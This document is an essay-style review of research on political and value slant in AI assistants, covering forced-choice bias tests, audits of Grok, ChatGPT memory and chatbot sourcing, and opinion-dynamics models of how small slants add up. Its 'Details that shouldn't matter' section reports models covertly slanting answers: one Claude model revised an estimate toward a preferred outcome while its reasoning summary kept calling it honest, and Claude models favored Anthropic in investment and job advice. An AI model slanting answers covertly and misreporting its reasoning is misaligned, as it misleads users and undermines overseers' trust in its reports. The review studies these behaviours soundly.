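*Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI test their models for political bias. Anthropic asks a model to argue each side of an issue and compares the results, while OpenAI asks a model the same question in differently slanted wordings. Such tests can catch an assistant that writes a stronger essay for one party than for the other.

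But neither company first tests which side the model would take if it had to choose, so a good result could mean that the model sets its position aside or that it has none. An assistant that argues well for both sides on request may still favor one when a user asks for help with a decision.

Pradhan and colleagues looked for this with six models and 220 questions that have no agreed answer, on public policy, moral dilemmas, etiquette, software and trust in AI. They first made each model pick a side several times. Then, in fresh conversations, they asked it either to argue for one side or the other, or to help a user who already leaned one way and said, "Help me think this through."

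Two other models scored each reply from −4 to +4. The researchers set the signs so that a positive score always favors the side the model had picked. Suppose a model picks building the new flats when it has to choose. A resident who leans toward the flats asks for help and gets a reply that scores +3. Another resident leans against them, asks the same question and gets a reply that scores +1. The researchers summarize the pair with two numbers:

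own influence = (3 + 1) ÷ 2 = 2

ask influence = (3 − 1) ÷ 2 = 1

*Own influence* is the average of the two scores. It measures how far the replies favor the model's side regardless of who asks. *Ask influence* is half the difference between the scores, and measures how far the replies follow the user. An assistant that agreed completely with both residents would score +4 and −4, giving an own influence of 0 and an ask influence of 4. One that insisted on the flats to both would score +4 twice, giving an own influence of 4 and an ask influence of 0.

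When the request was to argue for a side, all six models did so almost perfectly, with an average ask influence of 3.87 and an own influence near zero. They would presumably do well on a test like Anthropic's. When the user asked for help in thinking about a policy question, they behaved very differently from one another:

| Model | Own influence | Ask influence | Replies with no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
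| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 89% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 5% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 88% |

Only Grok argued strongly for its own position. When asked whether governments should cancel student debt on a large scale, it began every reply with "No", whichever side the user favored. Ministral, Qwen and GPT mostly supported whatever the user already thought. Claude and Muse usually declined to reach a conclusion, but when they had to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Claude on 4%.

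These results weaken the critics' case, at least on policy. For three of the six models, the user's lean affected the reply about ten times as much as the model's did. A person who gets back a stronger version of their own opinion may become surer of it, as Klapper's account of reinforcement describes, but this doesn't move the public in one direction. The pull toward the model's side was more than four times as strong on moral dilemmas as on policy, and Pradhan and colleagues could find no comparable test for bias on moral dilemmas.

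The models rarely told users that they were taking a side. Of the replies that criticized the user's position one-sidedly, 85% never stated a view as the model's own. Claude stated one in 42% of such replies and Grok in 1%.

The 85% figure is less worrying than it sounds. Grok's "No" leaves little doubt about the reply's position, even without "in my view". Also, replies were one-sidedly critical 46% of the time when the user leaned against the side the model had picked, and 16% of the time when the user leaned toward it. So about a quarter of the critical replies attacked the model's own position, perhaps because the user had asked for help thinking it through, and those replies can't have been steering anyone toward that position. The gap between 46% and 16% is better evidence of a slant than the 85% figure.

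The forced choice might create a position the model doesn't otherwise have. To check, the researchers read the internal activity of the three models whose weights are public. Ministral follows the user's politics almost completely, yet a simple classifier could predict which side it would pick from its activity while it processed a request, with 88% accuracy compared with 53% for guessing. Altering the same patterns of activity reversed the advice of two of the three models. The position therefore seems to exist already, even in a model whose answers barely show it on policy questions.

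The study used only one wording for each kind of request and ran the models with step-by-step reasoning off or at its lowest setting. Every user also said which way they leaned, and a resident who asks for a letter about the flats without stating an opinion might get a quite different letter.

### Details that shouldn't matter

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) avoid having to define neutrality by changing a detail that should not affect the answer. Value leakage, as they define it, occurs when a model's values influence its answer against the user's wishes. They infer those values from the model's statements or behaviour. They call the leakage covert if the answer and the model's written reasoning would lead a user to think the answer is unbiased.

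In the most artificial test, the user asks how many spots all living giraffes have in total and says the estimate will settle a bet. If the estimate is above a threshold, a good cause receives a donation, and if it is below, a bad cause does. In half of the prompts, the causes are swapped. A model that ignored the bet would favor the good cause about half of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro favored it about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 about 58%. In one run, the good cause needed an estimate below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 first calculated 54 million, then repeatedly revised the figure until it reached 36 million, while the summary of its reasoning kept describing the estimate as honest.

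Other tests were closer to ordinary use. In one, users asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years and mentioned that they were thinking of investing in a particular company. Claude models gave a lower chance when the company was Anthropic, Claude's developer. GPT showed no such bias, and Gemini leaned slightly against Google. In another test, the user was considering a better-paid but duller job and asked for research on how much interesting work matters. Claude models presented the research as more favorable to switching jobs when the offer came from Anthropic than when the user already worked there. The second result is especially relevant here because the user had asked for evidence, not an opinion, and the slant was in which papers the models chose and how they described them.

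None of these questions is about politics, and Betley and colleagues say the biases are often small. They developed most of the tests on Claude models, so the results aren't a fair ranking of companies. But the results show that a model can slant factual help without telling the user, which earlier studies of stated opinions couldn't establish.

### Instructions and memory

Slant in an AI product may come from something other than the model. Tsirtsis and colleagues audited "Explain this post", a button on the social network X that prompts the company's model, Grok, to give background on a post. They ran 39 posts that supported abortion rights and 39 that opposed abortion through Grok five times each, using the instructions that X had published. Each answer contained three short claims, for a total of 1,170. Another model, GPT-5.4, judged which side each claim supported.

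For posts in favor of abortion rights, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post and 10% opposed it. For posts against abortion, more than half supported the post and only 4% opposed it. After allowing for repeated answers about the same post, the researchers estimated that Grok supported anti-abortion posts 24 percentage points more often than posts in favor of abortion rights (95% interval 9 to 38).

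X's instructions contain four guidelines on what makes a good answer, and the researchers removed each one in turn. The lean depended mostly on a guideline to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary". ("Based" is internet slang for saying what you think regardless of who disapproves.) It added 20 points to the gap, and the difference that remained without it could have been due to chance.

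The guideline doesn't mention abortion, and it tells Grok to remain objective. X may not have known it would have this effect. An editor who wanted coverage to favor one side would normally have to tell the reporters, but here a general remark about tone changed the answers. The evidence comes from only 78 posts about abortion, all from 2016, so we can't tell how the same line affects answers about taxes or immigration.

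The researchers could trace this slant only because X publishes its instructions. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) proves, for a simple case, that a company can adjust a model's word probabilities as it writes so that the output exactly matches that of a differently trained model, provided the original model could have produced the same words. An outsider then can't tell the two apart from the text alone. The paper reports no evidence that any company does this to promote a political view, but it explains why an audit can find a slant without identifying who or what caused it.

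Audits that query a model directly, without the consumer product's instructions, can therefore overstate or understate the product's bias. Betley and colleagues found that adding the instructions from Anthropic's chat service often greatly reduced the bias in the giraffe test.

Consumer products also remember their users. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports an audit by Princeton researchers that tested the effect of this memory. In the last days before the 2026 midterm elections, 160 ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races installed a browser extension that sent political questions to ChatGPT from their own accounts. It sent each question twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two models rated the answers from −3 (favors the Democrats) to +3 (favors the Republicans), with no indication of which answers had used memory.

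ChatGPT's answers vary even under the same setting, so the researchers first measured how much two such answers differed. Switching memory on or off added 0.12 standard deviations to that difference, or about a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's party. These figures measure differences between texts, so they aren't comparable with the effects on people's opinions in earlier sections, even though both are in standard deviations.

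The shift is small, and the Algorithms+Elections Project found no substantial change in the sources or tone of the answers. The emphasis seems to have changed instead. In one case, a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy asked whom to vote for in the Senate race. With memory on, the assistant recommended the Democratic candidate and the judges scored its answer −3, compared with 0 with memory off. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice endorsed anyone. The results are preliminary, and the researchers expect some numbers to change.

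Memory could therefore reinforce people's existing views, as Bennett and Iyengar expected partisan news to do. In the study by Pradhan and colleagues, three models followed the user's lean. Together, these results suggest that a political assistant may divide its users slightly more often than it moves them all in the same direction. But memory only adds to whatever lean an answer already has, so an assistant could do both at once.

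### Sources, and who sets the topic

Skeptics can point out that users usually choose the topic, so assistants mostly can't set agendas as newscasts do. This rules out the simplest version of the critics' argument. The exceptions include conversations where a person asks what is in the news today or which issues matter in an election. The Princeton researchers found that memory changed the slant of answers most on questions about news. But in most conversations, the assistant's influence has to come from how it handles the subject the user chose.

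An assistant still has a good deal to choose when the user sets the topic and the goal. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat who asked Claude for help with the Los Angeles primary. The voter wanted links to well-regarded progressive groups and a way to stop Spencer Pratt, a Republican candidate for mayor. Claude supplied voter guides, described the races and advised voting for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over the council member Nithya Raman. The voter had specified the kind of source, but Claude picked the particular guides and the candidate.

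The assistants' choice of sources has drawn the most attention. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes a September Politico article by two analysts at NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. They asked seven chatbots about candidates and issues that had recently appeared on 12 "pink slime" sites, partisan websites that pose as independent local news. The chatbots cited at least one such site in 48.2% of their 168 answers, and only one answer mentioned that the source was partisan.

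The analysts built their questions from stories that pink slime sites had covered, so the 48.2% rate doesn't apply to election questions in general. A minor local story may have few other sources. In 7.7% of the answers, pink slime sites were the only sources cited in the text. ChatGPT cited them most often, in 17 of its 24 answers (70.8%), and Grok least often, in 7 of 24 (29.2%). With so few questions per chatbot, the smaller differences between the others could be due to chance.

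The chatbots cited left-leaning sites three times as often as right-leaning ones. The analysts think this may be because the left-leaning sites publish far more. If so, the slant comes from outside the company, and a campaign could produce it by publishing enough material, without paying for a place in the chatbot's answers. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports on a study that found that models reproduce a party's framing more coherently when the party uses it consistently in its campaign material, official records and news coverage. The study advised campaigns to influence the answers by making their candidates' positions clearer online.

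Developers can still decide which sites to trust. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, found that ChatGPT picked up sites of unknown origin that targeted key House races, while Google's products avoided promoting them. But Google's Gemini chatbot cited pink slime sites in 41.7% of its answers in the NewsGuard test. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) describes a study by Forum AI, which put more than 3,100 questions about the news to four chatbots. The chatbots cited state-controlled media, such as Russia's RT or China's Global Times, in 35% of answers about foreign policy. An answer about the Chinese government's position might properly quote a Chinese state newspaper, so whether the answer tells readers who runs the source matters more than the citation itself.

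Most of these audits test whether an answer favors the left or the right, which is only part of what worries the critics. Suppose a hundred residents ask for letters about the flats, half in favor and half against, and every letter discusses traffic but none mentions flooding. A test that compares arguments for and against would find the letters balanced, even though the council would never hear about the flood risk. To detect such omissions, auditors would have to list the considerations people raise without an assistant and count how many still appear when they use one.

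If an assistant's emphasis and sources change opinions, a large enough persuasion trial should detect it, as with framing. A trial would be more likely to miss a case like the Los Angeles voter's. The voter already wanted to stop Pratt, so Claude's answer may have affected only which of two other candidates the voter chose.

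## Models of how small shifts add up

Many of the slants that auditors find are small. An assistant that makes each letter about the flats slightly warmer would hardly change one resident's mind, but critics argue that the slant could still matter because the same assistant helps so many people.

Averaging many letters reduces independent errors but not a bias that all the letters share. Suppose 10,000 residents each ask an AI model to draft a letter to the council about proposed flats, and we score each letter from 0 (against the flats) to 1 (in favor). Each draft misses the resident's real opinion by about 0.1, some too high and some too low. If these errors are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of letters, to about 0.1 ÷ √10,000 = 0.001. Now suppose every draft also leans 0.02 toward the flats because they all come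 from the same model. The average will be about 0.02 too high, however many residents write.

People share errors even without AI. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, Vande Kerckhove, Martin and colleagues (2016) had people in groups of six estimate how much of a picture was a certain color, or how many objects it showed. Each person first guessed alone. If the errors in these guesses had been independent, one person's error would have been about 2.4 times as large as the error of the group's average guess. It was only 37% larger in the color task and 8% larger in the counting task, so people evidently shared much of their error. A slant in an assistant may add to these existing biases or offset them.

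If residents use several assistants, the overall slant is the average of the assistants' slants, weighted by how much people use each one. Suppose one assistant has 60% of users and leans 0.02 toward the flats, while the other has 40% and leans 0.02 against them. The overall slant is 0.6 × 0.02 − 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.004. With equal shares, the overall slant would be zero, but if both assistants leaned 0.02 the same way, it would still be 0.02, so competition wouldn't reduce it.

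The evidence mostly suggests that different models lean in similar directions. Tsirtsis and colleagues found similar leans in edited posts, and Röttger and colleagues found no case in which two of their three models significantly distorted readers' impressions of a writer in opposite directions. But one distortion the models shared made writers' political opinions seem more extreme, by 4.5 points out of 100. That pushes supporters and opponents apart, so it could make a town look more divided without changing its average opinion. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports more varied leans when AI agents passed opinions to one another. GPT models exaggerated both sides equally, a Llama model shifted everything downward, and a Claude model exaggerated mainly the negative side.

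Opposite slants can also change individuals' opinions without changing the average. *The Impact of External Sources on the Friedkin-Johnsen Model* (Out, Tu and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a network in which each person hears one of two opposed media sources. When the sources reach equal numbers of people, the average opinion does not change, but people can end up close to the source they hear.

When one of two sources reaches more people than the other, the average opinion drifts toward that source and can become extreme over enough rounds. However, Out and colleagues assume that people start each round from their latest opinion, and that the sources then move to stay a fixed percentage above or below the new average. An assistant with a fixed slant wouldn't keep moving ahead of its users in this way. Even with these assumptions, the drift can be slow. If 55% of people hear the higher source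 and the sources stay 10% above and below the average, the average takes at least 60 rounds to climb from 0.5 to 0.91.

### Opinions passed through an AI

People also influence one another, and Tsirtsis and colleagues built a mathematical model of how this affects a small slant. They adapted a 1990 model by Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen, in which people compromise between their initial views and the views of those around them. According to *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017), experiments have validated the original model for small and medium-size groups, whereas most models of opinion lack such validation.

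In the adapted version, an AI edits what people write before others read it. Each person's next opinion is:

xᵢ(t + 1) = λᵢxᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) × Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ f(xⱼ(t))

where the AI changes an opinion x into:

f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν

The symbols have these meanings:

- xᵢ(t) is person i's opinion after t rounds, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor).
- xᵢ(0) is the person's *innate* view, which never changes.
- λᵢ is the person's *stubbornness*, the weight they give their innate view. It lies between 0 and 1.
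- Wᵢⱼ is the share of person i's attention to others that goes to person j. These shares add up to 1, and Σⱼ means adding over all the people j.
- m is the weight the AI leaves on the writer's own opinion, also between 0 and 1. A lower m means heavier editing.
- ν (the Greek letter nu) is the AI's neutral point, the one opinion it leaves unchanged.

With m = 0.9 and ν = 0.7, for example, the AI turns a post at 0.5 into one at 0.52 and a post at 0.9 into one at 0.88. The edit directly affects only readers, who take the edited post for what the writer thinks. In the co-writing experiments, by contrast, the suggestions changed the writers' own opinions.

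To find the effect on the average opinion, Tsirtsis and colleagues add two conditions. Everyone is equally stubborn, and everyone has the same total influence on others, as when each pair of friends influences each other equally. The exact pattern of friendships then makes no difference to the average. Without the AI, the average would stay at the average innate view, which we can call a. With the AI, it settles at some distance s from a, where:

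s = (1 − λ) × [ms + (1 − m)(ν − a)]

The term (1 − m)(ν − a) is the *one-off bias*, meaning how far the AI would shift the average post if people had no influence on each other. The term ms is the part of the existing shift that survives another round of editing. People take up a fraction 1 − λ of both. Solving for s gives:

s = [(1 − λ) ÷ (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))] × one-off bias

The amplification factor, in square brackets, is greater than 1 only when m(1 − λ) is greater than λ. Since m is below 1, λ must be below 0.5, which means people have to give others' views more weight than their own innate view.

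Take m = 0.9, ν = 0.7 and an average innate view of 0.5. The one-off bias is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, and the long-run result depends on stubbornness:

| Stubbornness λ | Amplification factor | Long-run shift | Final average opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.74 | 0.095 | 0.595 |
| 0.3 | 1.89 | 0.038 | 0.538 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.018 | 0.518 |
| 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.008 | 0.508 |

A stubborn population therefore dampens the bias. Even in the least stubborn population, the average levels off at 0.595. It reaches 0.518 after one round and 0.533 after two, and each round closes 19% of the remaining distance. The average can never pass the AI's neutral point of 0.7. A round has no defined length in the model, so we can't tell whether the shift would take weeks or decades.

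A large amplification factor needn't mean a large shift. If the AI edits more lightly, with m = 0.99, the factor for λ = 0.1 rises from 4.74 to 8.26. But the one-off bias is now only 0.002, so opinion shifts by less than 0.02 in the end.

### Simulations on real networks

Tsirtsis and colleagues then dropped some of these conditions and ran simulations on real connections from Twitter, Facebook and Google Plus. The Twitter network has about 81,000 users and 1.8 million follower links. They replaced the straight-line formula for the AI with curves fitted to the posts that Gemma 3 12B had edited in their audit, but they invented the users' opinions and stubbornness.

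In one set of runs on abortion, 40% of users started out leaning in favor of it and the rest leaned against, with an average stubbornness of 0.3. The AI's bias was in favor. As the researchers increased the share of users whose posts went through the AI, the average opinion after 100 rounds moved further in that direction. Across topics, opinion shifted more when the editing bias was larger. The shift was greatest when the two camps were nearly equal in size and the AI favored the smaller one.

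The largest shift, found by trying many kinds of population, was 8.9 times the one-off bias. In the simple formula, a factor that high requires a λ of about 0.1 or less. The simulated networks don't meet the formula's conditions, so the formula may not match them exactly, but the simulations also gave larger shifts when users were less stubborn.

These results also depend on how people use the AI. In the simulations that produced the 8.9 figure, the researchers picked 60% of users at random, and those users put every post through the AI for all 100 rounds. Real users might leave a slanted assistant. In the eight-week trial by Velez and colleagues, people with the slanted version were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it (0.11 standard deviations on each measure), though they didn't send noticeably fewer messages during the trial.

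The simulated users also never reject an edit. This is somewhat plausible, because writers in the study by Röttger and colleagues preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in 63% of cases and clearly preferred their own in only 16%. But those writers had to try the AI as part of the study, and many people would otherwise write a short post without help.

The assumption that nothing counters the model's slant seems the hardest to defend. The simulations include one model with one slant, and no rival assistants, newspapers, campaigns or events. The formula would amplify any steady push on what people read by the same factor, including a newspaper's slant in the opposite direction.

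In further simulations, Tsirtsis and colleagues let behavior change over time. People became less stubborn as their contacts' posts moved away from their innate view, and less likely to use AI as their opinions became more extreme. Opinion shifted further toward the AI's side when AI use fell more sharply among people with strong opinions, and less far when stubbornness fell more sharply. Both results are the opposite of what I would have guessed from the main model. They suggest that the size of the shift depends a good deal on details that nobody has measured.

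### How stubborn people are

The most direct measurements come from Vande Kerckhove and colleagues. Their 861 participants made estimates, saw the other estimates in their group, and could then revise their own. Most moved less than halfway to the group's average, which corresponds to a λ above 0.5 for that round. They moved even less in the next round, and more than half of the original disagreement remained at the end. By the formula above, people like this would dampen an AI's bias.

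However, the researchers avoided political questions because they wanted to pay people for accuracy. People might hold a political opinion more firmly than a guess about the number of objects in a picture, but they might change their minds more easily about an obscure policy.

People often kept their opinions in other experiments too. In *Is there negative social influence?* (2014), participants kept exactly the same opinion in about half of the cases, partly because they liked round numbers. *Exploring the Role of Randomization on Belief Rigidity in Online Social Networks* (2024) describes beliefs as mostly rigid but reports that people still moved somewhat toward their peers, even peers who disagreed. Only about half of those who changed attributed the change to their peers, so social influence can go unnoticed too.

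Some evidence points the other way. *Statistical Physics Models of Belief Dynamics* (2017) fitted models to the beliefs of a close-knit, mostly liberal community. Social information outweighed people's own leanings on every question except their preferred presidential candidate. For how likely people were to vote, its fitted weight was 0.88. The exception for candidate preference is consistent with the campaign trials.

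In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) placed each participant in a group with five people who were secretly working for the researchers. On political statements, participants went along with the group 38% of the time. But people may go along with a group in public without believing what they say, and five people who all agree put much more pressure on someone than scattered, slightly altered posts do.

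Stubbornness therefore probably varies with the subject, so no single value of λ fits every subject. Under the model, critics have the most reason to worry about matters on which people have no firm view and look to others for guidance, and much less reason to worry about presidential elections.

### Whether exposure accumulates

Small shifts might also add up in one person who uses the same assistant every day, depending on how much of each shift remains when the next one occurs. In the trial by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 40% of a chatbot's effect remained after a month. If a similar conversation took place every month and always worked as well as the first, the total effect would approach 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + … = 1.67 times that of one conversation. If the conversations were weekly and the effect of each faded by the same proportion every week, the total would approach about five times.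 Repetition could therefore matter a good deal, but each further conversation would raise the total by less, even if people never tired of the same argument.

The trial by Velez and colleagues is the best test so far, and it found no accumulation. Participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for basic income averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations about it, compared with 0.78 among those with the fewest openings, but they were no more persuaded.

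That comparison is weaker than it looks because both numbers are small. By a rough calculation, if effects added up, people with more conversations should have moved about 0.03 standard deviations further than people with fewer. The trial's margin of error was too wide to rule out a difference of that size. The trial also cannot show what happens to someone who gets a slanted answer every day.

There are also signs in its data that the effect fades. It was 0.099 standard deviations among people whose conversations had offered an opening for basic income in the day before the final survey, 0.059 among those with an opening in the previous week, and 0.034 among all participants. These groups depend on what people chose to talk about, so the pattern is only suggestive.

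In Tsirtsis and colleagues' model, people's innate views never change, so the whole shift would eventually disappear if they stopped using the AI. Persuasion of real people faded less completely in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, where about 14% of the effect on attitudes remained after five to ten months. In a separate experiment on charitable giving, the researchers detected no effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

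If even a little of each shift becomes part of people's innate views, stubbornness slows the AI's influence but doesn't cap it. For the stubborn population in the table (λ = 0.7), if 14% of the shift became permanent each time opinions settled, the average would get halfway to the AI's neutral point after about 120 such periods. That is ten years if a period lasts a month, and longer than a lifetime if it lasts a year. This is my own rough extension of the model, but it shows why small shifts could still add up even if a study finds that most of the effect fades.

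### Assuming the influence in advance

Skeptics can reply that a simulation like this assumes the individual influence it is meant to demonstrate. The researchers programmed simulated readers to move toward the posts they see, so a slanted AI must shift opinion in the simulation unless every reader is completely stubborn. Tsirtsis and colleagues measured the slant in the edits but not how far real readers move in response, and that response determines whether a bias of 0.02 grows to 0.095 or shrinks to 0.008.

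I think this reply is right that the simulations are useful for working out what would follow if people were easily influenced, but aren't evidence that people are. Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026) blur this difference in their announcement, *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*, where they list the simulated effect on public opinion among their key findings, alongside the editing bias they had observed. In the paper, they are more careful and call for a large study of users on a real platform.

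The skeptics' preferred evidence, which comes from trials that randomize individuals, also has a gap here. These trials compare people who had a slanted assistant with people who didn't. If the first group passes its new opinions on to the second, both groups' opinions shift, and the difference between them understates the total effect. Researchers could get around this by randomizing whole communities. A platform could turn on an editing tool in some communities but not others, then compare average opinions months later, including those of people who never used the tool.
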